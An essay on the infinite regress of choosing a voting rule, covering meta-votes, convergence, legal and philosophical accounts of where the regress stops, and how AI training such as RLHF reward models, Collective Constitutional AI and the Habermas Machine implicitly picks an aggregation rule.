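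Every level has the same fixed menu of voting rules. A level 1 rule picks an option, a level 2 rule picks one of the level 1 rules, a level 3 rule picks one of the level 2 rules, and so on. A rule at any level therefore eventually leads to an option. For example, if Borda at level 2 picks antiplurality at level 1, and antiplurality picks c, then Borda at level 2 leads to c. Voters who care only about results rank the rules at each level by the options they lead to.

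### Deadlock

The 100 voters are deadlocked. Their three rules lead to three different options, and the same disagreement recurs at each level, so adding more levels won't resolve it.

The same is true of any menu of neutral rules that matches the options one to one. If there are more options than rules, a disagreement at level 1 may disappear at level 2, because the options that no rule leads to have been eliminated. In the example with three voters and five options, Borda and the dictatorship of voter 1 disagree at level 1, but both pick the dictatorship at level 2, so both now lead to a. But if all the rules still lead to different options at level 2, they will at every higher level.

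### Convergence

If each of the three rules reduces to a majority vote between the two groups of the 41 voters, all three pick antiplurality at level 2. They then all lead to c, so it doesn't matter which level 2 rule the group uses, and a level 3 is unnecessary.

The regress converges if, at some level, every rule on the menu leads to the same result. A research project summarized in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research in Japan, calls this "regress convergence". The project considered large societies whose members care only about results, and found that with three options and a menu of plurality, Borda and antiplurality, the regress converges about 98% of the time.

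Like Koray's test, the definition is lenient about ties. The regress counts as convergent if at least one set of orderings of the tied rules makes the rules agree, and the orderings can differ from level to level.

A simple example helps explain why convergence is so common under this definition. Suppose the number of voters is odd, the three rules lead to only two options, x and y, and a majority prefers x.

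If two of the rules lead to x, and every voter ranks the same one of them just ahead of the other, that rule gets a majority of the first places and no last places. Plurality, antiplurality and Borda therefore all pick it, so all three lead to x at the next level.

If only one rule leads to x, plurality picks it because a majority ranks it first. Borda also picks it if the two rules that lead to y share the remaining points evenly. At least two rules then lead to x at the next level, so the previous argument applies and the regress converges by level 3.

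It can't converge to y. Plurality can lead to y only if the majority splits its first places between two rules that lead to x. But when two rules lead to x, Borda always picks one of them.

Apart from exact ties, the only remaining obstacle is deadlock, where the three rules lead to three different options. Under impartial anonymous culture, Diss and colleagues put the share of deadlocks at 1.19% for a large electorate, so the regress converges in the other 98.8% of cases. Under impartial culture, it converges in 98.2%. In a deadlock every rule picks itself, so the menu is as stable as it can be, but voting at higher levels still doesn't settle which option the group should choose.

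### How much depends on ties

The table shows the results for the 41 voters at each level under three ways of treating ties. Each cell lists the options that plurality, Borda and antiplurality lead to, in that order.

| Level | Majority vote between the groups | Averaged points | Most helpful orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a, c | a, a, c | a, a, c |
| 2 | c, c, c | c, c, a | c, c, a |
| 3 | c, c, c | a, c, c | c, c, c |
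| 4 and above | c, c, c | a, c, c | c, c, c |

With averaged points, the regress never converges. At level 3, the 21 voters who want c split their first places between plurality and Borda, which get 10.5 each. Antiplurality, which now leads to a, gets 20, so plurality picks antiplurality. From then on, plurality leads to a at every level, while Borda and antiplurality lead to c.

The same thing happens whenever there are two options and the majority is no larger than two thirds. The majority's first-place votes are split between two rules, so the minority's choice wins under plurality. Votes are nearly even under impartial culture, so with averaging the regress almost never converges in a large electorate unless all three rules agree from the start. Diss and Merlin calculate that they do so in about 53.5% of cases, far below 98%.

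The orderings that allow convergence require some coordination. At level 2, the 41 voters have to divide almost evenly over whether plurality or Borda comes first, and at level 3 the 21 who want c have to agree on one of the two. The 20 who want a could also interfere at level 2 by all ranking Borda ahead of plurality. Borda would then lead to a, unless most of the other 21 ranked plurality ahead of Borda. The 98% figure therefore measures how often convergence is possible. Whether a real group would converge depends on how its members order rules they have no reason to distinguish.

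### How much depends on the menu

If the menu contains only two of the three rules in the 100-voter example, they converge at level 2, on c if Borda is left out and on b otherwise. Whoever draws up the menu can therefore decide whether the result is c, b or a deadlock.

Small changes to a rule can also matter. Suppose the 41 voters replace Borda with a scoring rule that gives 2 points for first place and 1.2 instead of 1 for second. This rule also leads to *a* at level 1, with 52 points to 51.6 for *c*. At level 2, it gives antiplurality 42 points and splits 89.2 between plurality and the new rule, so at least one of those two must beat antiplurality however the voters order them. The new rule and antiplurality therefore both lead to *a* at level 2, while plurality leads to *c*. The same calculation applies at every higher level, so the regress never converges, even with the orderings most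 favorable to convergence.

Longer menus can make convergence impossible for a simpler reason. If the menu contains the dictatorships of two voters with different favourites, the two rules will never produce the same outcome, because each leads to its dictator's favourite at every level. Dictatorships pass Koray's test because of this same property, but it also makes them the worst rules to have on the menu if the group hopes to converge.

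### What the voters need to know

At level 2, as at level 1, voters can rank the rules only if they know how everyone else ranks the options. The 41 voters have to know this very accurately, because the single changed ballot that would let Borda pick itself would also, with helpful orderings, make the regress converge to option a instead of option c.

With two options, the regress can converge only to the one that a majority prefers, so a group that knew this could simply hold a majority vote between them. Some members might object to using majority rule, but convergence shows that the other rules on the menu would eventually give the same answer.

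This assumes that voters judge rules by their results at every level. If they can rank rules freely, as in Houy's work, stability at one level need not carry over to the next.

### What convergence justifies

According to the summary in KAKEN, the result implies that a group could have rational grounds for using Borda on a particular issue, even after taking the regress into account.

This seems too strong, because the rules converge on an option, not on a rule. With the 41 voters they converge on c, which Borda would not elect, so if convergence supports any level 1 rule here, it supports antiplurality. Convergence gives the group a reason to accept the option, but even when Borda elects that option, convergence gives no reason to prefer Borda to the other rules that elect it.

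It isn't clear how good a reason it is, either. Suppose 11 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking of options |
|---|---|
| 4 | a > b > c |
| 2 | b > a > c |
| 3 | b > c > a |
| 2 | c > a > b |

Plurality, Borda and antiplurality all pick b, so the regress converges at level 1 and nobody needs to vote on the rules. Yet a is the Condorcet winner, beating both b and c by 6 votes to 5. If someone adds the Copeland rule to the menu, it picks a, and the six voters who prefer a to b can support it. With suitable rankings of the rules, all four rules then lead to a by level 3. They can no longer converge to b, because Copeland follows the majority preference at every level.

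So three rules agree on b, and the same three rules plus one more agree on a. Agreement at a higher level lets the group stop arguing about the rules on its menu, but a voter who thinks the menu left out the right rule still has her original objection.

The example with Borda and the dictatorship of voter 1 is worse, because the two rules converge on the dictatorship at level 2.

### One person deciding how to decide

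A single person can face a similar regress. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, studies someone who can take either $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She knows the terms but not whether the number is prime, so she can also try to work that out before choosing. She may not know how long that would take or whether her calculator can do it, so she could look into that first, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which gives her further options for reducing it.

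Economists who study limited rationality often assume that people choose the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. The regress makes this assumption look inconsistent, because if choosing the best action is too hard for someone, choosing the best procedure may be just as hard.

Lipman asks whether there is a single list of options that contains every way for a decision maker to resolve her uncertainty about the items on that list. Adding one level after another may not produce such a list, even if there are infinitely many levels. A procedure could use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on without end. No single level would contain that whole procedure.

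His solution is to continue the sequence beyond all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence reaches a *fixed point*, where another level adds nothing new. Roughly, this is because a procedure can branch in only a limited number of ways, and a long enough sequence goes past that limit. He also has to restrict how much a single calculation can reveal, because otherwise there would always be more procedures than the decision-maker's existing uncertainty could cover.

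The person doesn't have to work through these levels, which are only a way of describing her problem completely. Once the description is complete, she chooses whatever looks best to her. Her view of the options may be badly mistaken, but she has nothing else to base the choice on. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes her initial impressions as given.

### Why a group is different

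Economists have looked for a similar fixed point for groups. Alameddine (1990), in *Some Problems of Infinite Regress in Social-Choice Models*, considers a society that must choose its institutions through some process, which is itself an institution. He looks for a "universal mechanism", a game whose moves include every possible proposal to change its rules. Building on work by Spyros Vassilakis, he uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that can treat whole collections of games as single objects. If the step from each level to the next is continuous in a suitable sense, the sequence of levels has a limit, which is a fixed point.

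Continuity is a substantial assumption. It fails at the first infinite level in Lipman's problem, which is why he needs longer sequences. Lagunoff (1992), in *Fully Endogenous Mechanism Selection on Finite Outcome Sets*, also studies the regress, for settings with finitely many possible outcomes where choosing the mechanism is part of the problem.

But even with a fixed point, the members of a group might disagree about which option is best, whereas one person can choose what looks best to her. Alameddine requires the outcome to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own move, but he considers this necessary and not sufficient for a solution. A game can have several equilibria that favour different players. An earlier version of Lipman's paper extends his approach to games, but there too each player chooses for herself.

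The example of the 100 voters shows that a fixed point may settle little. The voters are at a fixed point from the start, because level 2 adds nothing to level 1, but they still disagree.

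## Where the regress can stop

The 100 voters can repeat their meta-vote at every level and still disagree, so something other than another vote has to settle how to count their votes. A long chain of rules is a problem only if it has no end, or if it ends somewhere that the losers have no reason to respect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What about the infinite regress problem?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that legal rules are often nested several deep. For example, a debt may come from a judgment, which comes from a court's power, which comes from a statute.

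### Everyone agrees once

Grotius claimed that a people can give itself to a king. In reply, Rousseau asks in *The Social Contract* (1762) what first made it a people, and what right a hundred men who want a master have to choose for ten who don't. He argues that a majority can bind a minority only if everyone once agreed to let majorities decide.

Real agreement ends the regress, because it needs no counting rule. If all 100 voters want Borda, then plurality, runoff, Borda and every other rule that always picks a unanimous favorite will choose Borda, so nobody can complain that the result depended on how the group counted.

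The difficulty is getting everyone to agree. Buchanan and Tullock thought agreement was easier to reach on constitutions than on ordinary decisions, because people choosing a constitution can't tell which side they will be on later. Barbera and Jackson's identical voters are an example, but voters may stop agreeing once they learn that they differ in how they feel about change.

Rousseau thought that people who reject the founding agreement remain outside it without invalidating it, and that once the state exists, anyone who lives there has consented. Hume had already argued in 1748 that a poor man who can't afford to leave his country no more consents to its government by staying than someone carried onto a ship asleep consents to obey the captain by staying aboard.

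Buchanan and Tullock instead treat unanimity as the standard a constitution must meet. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that this favours whatever already exists. Suppose a factory's smoke would drift over a village. If the factory is already running, its owner can veto a ban on smoke. If it hasn't been built, any villager can veto the permit. The people and their interests are the same in both cases, but whoever prefers the status quo wins.

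The same thing happens at a founding. If nine of ten settlers want simple majority and the tenth wants no collective decisions at all, a unanimity requirement gives the tenth what he wants. Its defenders can say that it forces nothing on him, but it leaves the nine without a government, and they never consented to that either. So although unanimous agreement needs no voting rule, *requiring* unanimity is itself a voting rule, and the nine can ask who chose it.

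### Majority among equals

Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), argued that people who agree to form one community have already agreed to let the majority act for it. He reasoned that a body can move in only one direction, so it has to go where the greater force carries it. He also thought that a community that needed everyone's consent for each decision would soon dissolve.

This is a good argument against unanimity, but a weaker one for majority rule. A community can also hold together under an elected council or a 60% threshold. And if force is what matters, it isn't obvious why each person should count the same.

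Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) gives a moral reason for counting everyone's view equally. Citizens need common laws but disagree about justice, and majority decision gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. His later article *Five to Four* (2014) lists three usual defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it finds the best answer, and it respects political equality. Equality is the most promising place for the regress to stop, because the other two defences depend on how quickly and how well majorities decide, which people may dispute.

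Christiano, in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, objects that Waldron's argument leads to a regress. If disagreement about justice is a reason to hand the question to a procedure, then disagreement about procedures should be a reason to hand that question to a further procedure, and so on. If Waldron could stop at majority decision even though people dispute it, then someone else could stop at a list of basic rights that people also dispute. Christiano also doubts that reasonable disagreement is as common as Waldron thinks.

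Waldron answers that we must rely on a very thin idea of equal respect, because any richer one would favour one side's controversial views. He suspects that only majority decision is consistent with this thin idea, though he doubts that one can prove it. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because even if every view of equal respect is controversial, majority rule is one of them and has no special claim to neutrality.

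Eisgruber seems right about this. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also treats all voters and all options alike. Rejecting that method requires a further reason, such as the belief that a larger group should always beat a smaller one. Most people probably believe this when there are only two options. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

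The argument settles less when there are three options, because plurality, runoff and Borda all reduce to majority voting with two options but each pick a different winner for the 100 voters. Someone committed to majorities has a good case for b, which beats both a and c in head-to-head votes. If the majorities formed a cycle, so that each option lost to another, she would have no such case for any of them.

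### A rule that endorses itself

Self-selectivity and self-stability suggest another way to stop the regress. If a group uses Borda to choose a voting rule and the result is Borda, one could say that the rule needs no support from a higher level, because the group can apply it to its own choice of rule without having to change anything.

But far too many rules pass this test. Every dictatorship chooses itself, and the society of 16 voters had four self-stable thresholds, ranging from 6 to 14. The fact that a rule chooses itself doesn't show that it is good, since a bad rule can do the same. Barbera and Jackson don't claim that self-stable constitutions are better than others.

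A rule that doesn't pick itself may seem to be in a worse position. In the earlier example with five voters and four options, Borda picks y, but it also picks plurality over itself, and plurality picks x. Someone who thinks Borda should decide everything therefore has to support both y and x, so some of what she believes must be wrong.

If she thinks that Borda is the right way to choose among candidates but a bad way to choose among rules, she can support y without contradicting herself. This distinction has precedent, since many organizations use one rule for ordinary business and another for amendments. But she then needs a separate argument for whatever rule she would use to choose among rules, which brings back the question that self-support was meant to answer.

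Failing the test also matters less when the failure is remote. By Koray's theorem, all the familiar rules fail somewhere, so failing somewhere is no reason to prefer one of them to another. A failure is more serious when it occurs at the group's actual profile, against a rival that people might really propose. The members could then use their own rule to replace it, which should concern a group that wants a lasting rule, even if it thinks the rule is fair.

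### A rule that people already follow

Lawyers face the same regress. If every valid law gets its validity from an earlier valid law, then each one needs an infinite chain of earlier laws. No law has such a chain, so no law would be valid.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the chain ends in a social practice. Officials share a "rule of recognition", which they use to identify what counts as law. British judges, for example, treat what Parliament enacts as law. No further law makes this rule valid. It exists because officials follow it and criticize those who don't.

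The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found a puzzle in cases where the highest rule changes itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets the puzzle out as a deduction. Suppose a constitution allows an amendment if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it, and the states want to replace this clause with one that requires a national referendum instead. The argument for the new clause would be:

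1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if a referendum approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Since the premises are consistent with each other, no valid argument can lead from them to a conclusion that contradicts one of them.

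The new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to stay in the argument as a premise even if the two apply at different times. If Ross is right, the highest amendment clause can never amend itself.

Ross avoided this result by supposing an unwritten rule above the constitution. It requires people to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. This rule can never change, because if it could, it would need another rule above it and the regress would continue.

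Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, calls this an arbitrary place to stop. He sees no reason to believe that legal systems contain such a rule, except that Ross needs one to avoid the contradiction. Practice also counts against Ross. By Suber's count, 47 American states have amended their own amendment clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes, and no one who opposed them in court raised the paradox.

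Suber thinks that law can tolerate the contradiction, because a rule becomes law when people and officials accept it as law, whether or not anyone can deduce it from earlier rules. He compares this to a contract. The parties can replace a clause that says how to amend the contract, because the contract's authority comes from their agreement and not from the old clause.

Acceptance can even come after a decision is made. Hart observed that courts sometimes decide questions about their own powers that no existing rule covers, and gain the authority to decide them only when everyone accepts the result. The Senate majorities that ended the filibuster for nominations gained authority in a similar way, because senators have treated those changes as binding ever since.

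Hart's theory is the best account of how the regress stops in real institutions, but it offers no guidance on which rule to accept. Suber describes it as explaining "legality, not legitimacy". People can accept a law in Hart's sense while knowing nothing about it or gaining nothing from it, so a dictatorship that officials reliably obey also has a rule of recognition.

Acceptance also doesn't help much when a group hasn't yet accepted a rule. If 60 members of a new club treat runoff as binding and 40 treat plurality as binding, the club has no shared practice. Saying that the larger group's practice counts would assume majority rule.

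Suber does add one moral argument, that an unchangeable rule would give its makers more freedom at the expense of their descendants. This is a reason to keep every rule open to amendment, but it doesn't favour any particular starting rule.

### Counting views about procedures

If people disagree about the right procedure, a group could use that disagreement as part of its evidence. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich (2005) assumes, without trying to prove it, that the group's own views about procedures should determine how it decides. He grants that one might reject this premise, for instance by arguing that people are poor judges of procedures.

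Voting on the procedure first could respect those views, but Dietrich thinks it unlikely to work. There may be many more procedures than options, and procedures are harder to compare. A group that can't agree on how to choose among four candidates probably won't agree on how to choose among procedures. Even if it did, the winning procedure might be nearly as controversial as the losing ones.

Dietrich's alternative is to skip the choice of procedure. Each person submits a ballot on the options and also names the procedure she thinks is right. The group applies each person's procedure to all the ballots and counts the result as one vote for that option. The option with the most votes wins. Dietrich calls this the *counting rule*.

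In his example, 30 people choose among four candidates. Ten think plurality is right, ten favour Borda and ten favour the Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until someone has a majority. Plurality elects candidate 1, while Borda and Hare both elect candidate 2. Candidate 2 therefore wins by 20 to 10, although the group never settles whether Borda or Hare is better.

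If 14 people favoured plurality and eight favoured each of the others, plurality would win a plurality vote among the procedures and elect candidate 1. Under the counting rule, candidate 2 would still win, by 16 to 14.

Dietrich proves that only the counting rule meets the following conditions. The decision must not depend on who submitted which procedure. If an option is tied for first place and one more person's procedure switches to it, that option must win outright. The decision must depend only on the results of people's procedures, and no option may get special treatment.

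The last condition doesn't suit every decision. Suppose three people's procedures lead to building two houses, one house and no house respectively. The counting rule declares a three-way tie, though one house is the natural compromise. Dietrich therefore limits his argument to decisions where it would be wrong to assume that some options are closer together than others, such as an election between candidates.

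A bigger problem is that people may lie about which procedure they think is right. If each of the 100 voters names the rule that elects her favourite, 40 name plurality, 35 name runoff and 25 name Borda. Option a then wins with 40, just as if the group had held an ordinary plurality vote. Dietrich admits that the counting rule is highly manipulable and suggests collecting people's views on procedures before they have a particular decision in mind. This would help, but Barbera and Jackson's voters disagree about thresholds even when all they know is how likely they are to favour change.

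Even if voters are honest, the familiar objection to plurality voting also applies to counting the results of people's procedures. Suppose 12 people's procedures lead to a, 10 people's lead to b and 8 people's lead to c, and the 8 would consider b a more proper result than a. The counting rule picks a, although 18 of the 30 people think b has the better claim.

The counting rule avoids the objection only because each person names a single procedure. Dietrich concedes that if people were also asked which other procedures they found acceptable, there would be several plausible ways to combine the answers, and the usual dilemmas would arise again.

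### Deriving the first rule from shared principles

*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes that a new community agree on principles instead of a rule, and then derives the rule from those principles. The community only accepts or rejects proposals, one at a time. The first three principles are that the votes always settle the matter, that extra support never hurts a proposal, and that it doesn't matter who the supporters are. Together, these imply that a proposal passes only if its number of supporters reaches a fixed threshold.

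The fourth principle is that the group can't accept two proposals if nobody could approve both. In a community of ten, a threshold of five would let five members pass a plan to build a road and the other five pass a plan to leave the land empty, so the threshold must be at least six. The fifth principle is to start with the lowest threshold that the other principles allow, which is simple majority.

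Members who then want a different threshold need enough votes under the present one to change it. A further principle requires that they also have enough votes under the new one. Abramowitz and colleagues describe this requirement as a ban on hypocrisy.

Suppose that three of the ten members want a threshold of 6, one wants 7 and six want 8. The six have enough votes under simple majority to raise the threshold to 8, but they can't, because the change would not pass under a threshold of 8. Seven members want at least 7, so the community can raise the threshold to 7, and it stays there.

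California's ACA 13 rested on much the same idea. Meeting the new threshold isn't enough on its own, though. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) note that if a simple majority can amend the rules, three fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds threshold to three fifths and then pass what they want. That change meets the new threshold, so only the requirement to meet the old one as well prevents it.

The derivation is clear, but it depends heavily on the fifth principle. The other four allow any threshold from 6 to 10, and Abramowitz and colleagues mention unanimity as a possible replacement for the fifth. The result also depends on the starting point. The same ten members reach 7 from simple majority, but if they began with unanimity, they would all agree to lower the threshold to 8 and then stop, because only four of them want to go lower. A member who wants 8 therefore has a good reason to reject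 the fifth principle, and the community does not yet have a rule for overruling her.

So this approach, too, relies on unanimous agreement at the founding. People may agree more easily on principles than on a rule, but perhaps only until they work out what the principles imply. The community must also know who its members are before it starts. Abramowitz and colleagues assume a fixed membership and leave open the question of how it is decided, which is close to the question Rousseau asked Grotius.

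### A start and a reason

Someone who asks why a group counts votes as it does may want to know how the practice began or may want a reason to accept it. The members' acceptance explains how it began. For example, a new committee often takes its first vote by a show of hands because somebody suggests it and nobody objects. No one has to choose a rule for choosing that rule, so the regress does not start.

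A member who loses the vote can still ask for a reason to accept the result, and the fact that everyone went along is a weak one. Waldron offers her a reason if she accepts his view of equality, and Dietrich does if she thinks people's views about procedures should decide. Abramowitz and colleagues can show her that the rule follows from principles she has agreed to. But none of these arguments can start a practice by itself, because someone still has to collect the ballots and the others have to treat the result as binding.

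Only unanimous agreement gives a group both a way to adopt its first rule and a reason to accept that rule, at least for the people who took part and weren't under pressure. Self-support provides neither, because a group must already be using a rule before the rule can choose itself, and many bad rules choose themselves.

A reason that needs no further support may be too much to ask for. Suber points out that defending a claim about the source of law with premises leads to either a circle or a regress, as it does with any other theory. The law still functions despite this. A group can reasonably settle for a reason that the losing side could accept. If the 100 voters have always used plurality, custom explains why a wins, but it gives the 60 who rank a last little reason to accept the result. If b wins, the group can at least tell the 40 who lose that most voters prefer b to a and most prefer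 b to c.

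## Who should choose the aggregation rule for an AI system

An AI company that trains a model on many people's opinions has to combine those opinions, so it relies on a voting rule even if it never holds a vote. The people who supply the opinions rarely have a say in choosing that rule, and most of them probably don't know it exists.

### Who chooses the rule now

Many companies train their chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The company uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard way of fitting the scores assumes that

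chance that a rater prefers a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two answers.

This formula treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters want different things, the scores rank the answers by Borda count. Roughly, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, match its actual win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how often they win, as Borda count does.

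Suppose the 100 voters are raters, and a, b and c are three ways for a chatbot to answer a question about abortion: declining to answer (a), summarizing both sides (b) or arguing for one side (c). Answer b wins 62.5% of its comparisons, c wins 47.5% and a wins 40%, so the training favours b. Plurality would have favoured a, and a runoff would have favoured c.

The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who see every pair of answers equally often. The second assumption matters even with only five raters. If three of them rank the answers a > b > c, two rank them b > c > a, and they compare every pair equally often, b wins 70% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so b gets the highest score. If the company never asks them to compare b with c, a gets the highest score, because 60% of the raters prefer it to each of the others.

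Raters can also change the result by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Three raters like option a best. If two of them falsely say they prefer c to b, b's win rate falls to 50% and a wins.

A company that wanted a different rule could change the *loss function*, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed one loss function to imitate the Copeland rule and another to imitate the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' comparisons. Both rules would rank *a* first for the five raters. The imitation of Copeland looks loose, though, because its loss function gives more weight to larger majorities and Copeland ignores their size.

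Engineers choose the voting rule when they choose a loss function and a way of sampling pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the choice of rule as often unintentional. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) notes that developers keep their rules private, and proposes that they disclose them in model cards, the public summaries that accompany many models.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, helps a group find a statement that its members can agree on. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts 16 statements from the members' written opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The machine keeps the winner under the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise compares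 chains of majority victories. It repeats this until it has four statements. The members then rank those four, and the Schulze method picks the final winner. The developers, rather than the members, chose the Schulze method.

Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, had more influence over what they voted on. The team asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then turned the most widely accepted statements into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

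To decide which statements were widely accepted, the team used a measure called *group-aware consensus*. An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and a statement's score was

share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose 70% of the participants are in the first group and the rest are in the second. If everyone in the first group and 70% of the second agree with a statement, 91% of all participants agree with it. But it scores only 0.70, which would have kept it out of the constitution because the cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets in.

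This is a reasonable way to protect the smaller group, but the team chose it, not the participants. The team also set the cut-off so that the new constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, wrote 21 statements to start the process, and moderated the submissions, which left 275 statements. Huang and colleagues openly list these decisions so that others can make them differently.

OpenAI's collective alignment work in 2025 gave participants a similar role. OpenAI had about 1,000 people judge possible answers, compared their judgments with its Model Spec (its written rules for how its models should behave), and revised parts of the Spec. OpenAI decided how to combine the judgments and which disagreements called for a revision.

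Sometimes the AI system chooses the rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models the ratings of two users and asked for a joint recommendation. In one example, the first user rates option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rates C at 9 and D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 to 8, but D has the higher minimum rating, 4 to 1.

When the request didn't say who should choose between these two standards, the models recommended an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user told them not to decide the trade-off, they almost always explained both options and asked which standard to use. When the user told them to decide, they always did, but their choices differed. On ratings from real film viewers, Qwen 3.6 Plus picked the option with the higher total 86% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 41%. All three applied either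 standard perfectly when told which one to use.

A user who lets the model decide therefore doesn't know which rule they will get. In a separate test where nobody specified who should choose, repeating the same request changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

### How much the rule changes the output

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it can ignore a large minority. They propose a standard called the *proportional veto core*, under which a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the available statements to it. The larger the group, the fewer statements it has to prefer.

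Suppose 60 people rank three statements a > b > c and 40 rank them b > c > a. The Schulze method picks a, by 60 votes to 40, but the veto standard requires b. Under that standard, a group can block a statement if the share of statements they all prefer to it is larger than the share of people outside the group. The 40 can block a because they prefer two thirds of the statements to it, which is more than 60%. All 100 people together can block c because they all prefer b to it. No group can block b, because the 60 people who prefer a to it prefer only one third of the statements, and they would need more than 40%.

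To compare rules on a larger scale, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with invented biographies. For each person, the model wrote a statement on each of six political topics and ranked all the statements from that person's point of view. Each voting rule used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The scores below measure how far the winning statements fell short of the veto standard for all 100 people, so lower is better.

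| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

The rules' scores were in the same order on all six topics, and plurality always did worse than picking a statement at random. Since the average scores differ, the rules must sometimes have picked different statements from the same rankings, but we can't tell from the averages how often.

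Veto by consumption was bound to do well in the table, because it is a method for finding statements that meet the veto standard and the score is based on that standard. The table therefore doesn't show that it is the best rule. Someone who thinks that a majority of 60 should beat a minority of 40 would want a different score. Another weakness is that the voters were invented, but the standard rules came in the same order on rankings from real elections and surveys.

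Letting a language model write the common-ground statement doesn't avoid the problem. When all the voters were conservatives, a model given only the topic of abortion wrote statements with an average score of 0.28, where lower is better. Random statements averaged 0.18. Giving the model 20 of the voters' statements and rankings improved its score only to 0.20.

### The case for leaving the choice to designers

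Few researchers argue outright that developers alone should choose the rule, but much of the technical work gives them better tools for doing so. An and colleagues, for example, want to make aggregation "an explicit and controllable design choice" but don't discuss who should control it.

One argument for letting designers choose the rule is their competence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that any method without dictators or vetoes has to relax Arrow's independence condition. Many methods do this, each with different faults, and most chatbot users don't know enough to compare them.

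Designers can also test rules before using them, without holding a meta-vote. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose a test that randomly splits the voters in half, applies each candidate rule to both halves, and measures how much the two resulting rankings disagree. After many splits, it selects the rule with the least average disagreement. The idea is that a good rule's results shouldn't depend much on which people happened to take part.

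For the original 100 voters, a rough calculation gives an average disagreement of 0.82 pairs of options for plurality, 0.41 for Borda and 0.05 for antiplurality. The test would select antiplurality, which chooses option b. This makes sense because first choices are almost evenly divided, while nobody ranks b last.

The test is less helpful for the group of 60 and 40. Plurality and antiplurality both score about 0.05 there, and the scores are exactly equal by symmetry. But plurality picks a, which 40 people rank last, and antiplurality picks b. Both rules are consistent, so consistency can't settle whether the 60 should get their way.

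Berker and colleagues also prove that their method can rank an option lower after some voters move it up their rankings, because the change can make the method switch to a different rule. Someone still has to supply the candidate rules and decide how to measure disagreement.

The last argument for letting designers choose the rule is that they can avoid the regress by picking one without first deciding how to pick, as a new committee does with its first show of hands. But this doesn't give people who dislike the results a reason to accept them.

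Competence and testing are good reasons to let experts work out what each rule does and discard those that work badly. They are weaker reasons to let experts choose between Schulze and a veto rule, because that choice depends on how much protection a minority deserves, and experts in voting theory have no special authority on that.

### The case for letting the population vote

Huang and colleagues start from what they call a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave. They also cite Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who argues that people who disagree about values might still accept principles that come from a fair procedure, one that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Their argument is about how models behave, but it seems to extend to the voting rule, since the rule helps determine that behaviour.

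A population vote would also limit the developer's power. A company that chooses the rule after seeing the 100 raters' opinions can get whichever of the three answers it wants and still claim that the public chose it. However, a company can also give up this power by publishing its rule before it collects any opinions, which doesn't require a meta-vote.

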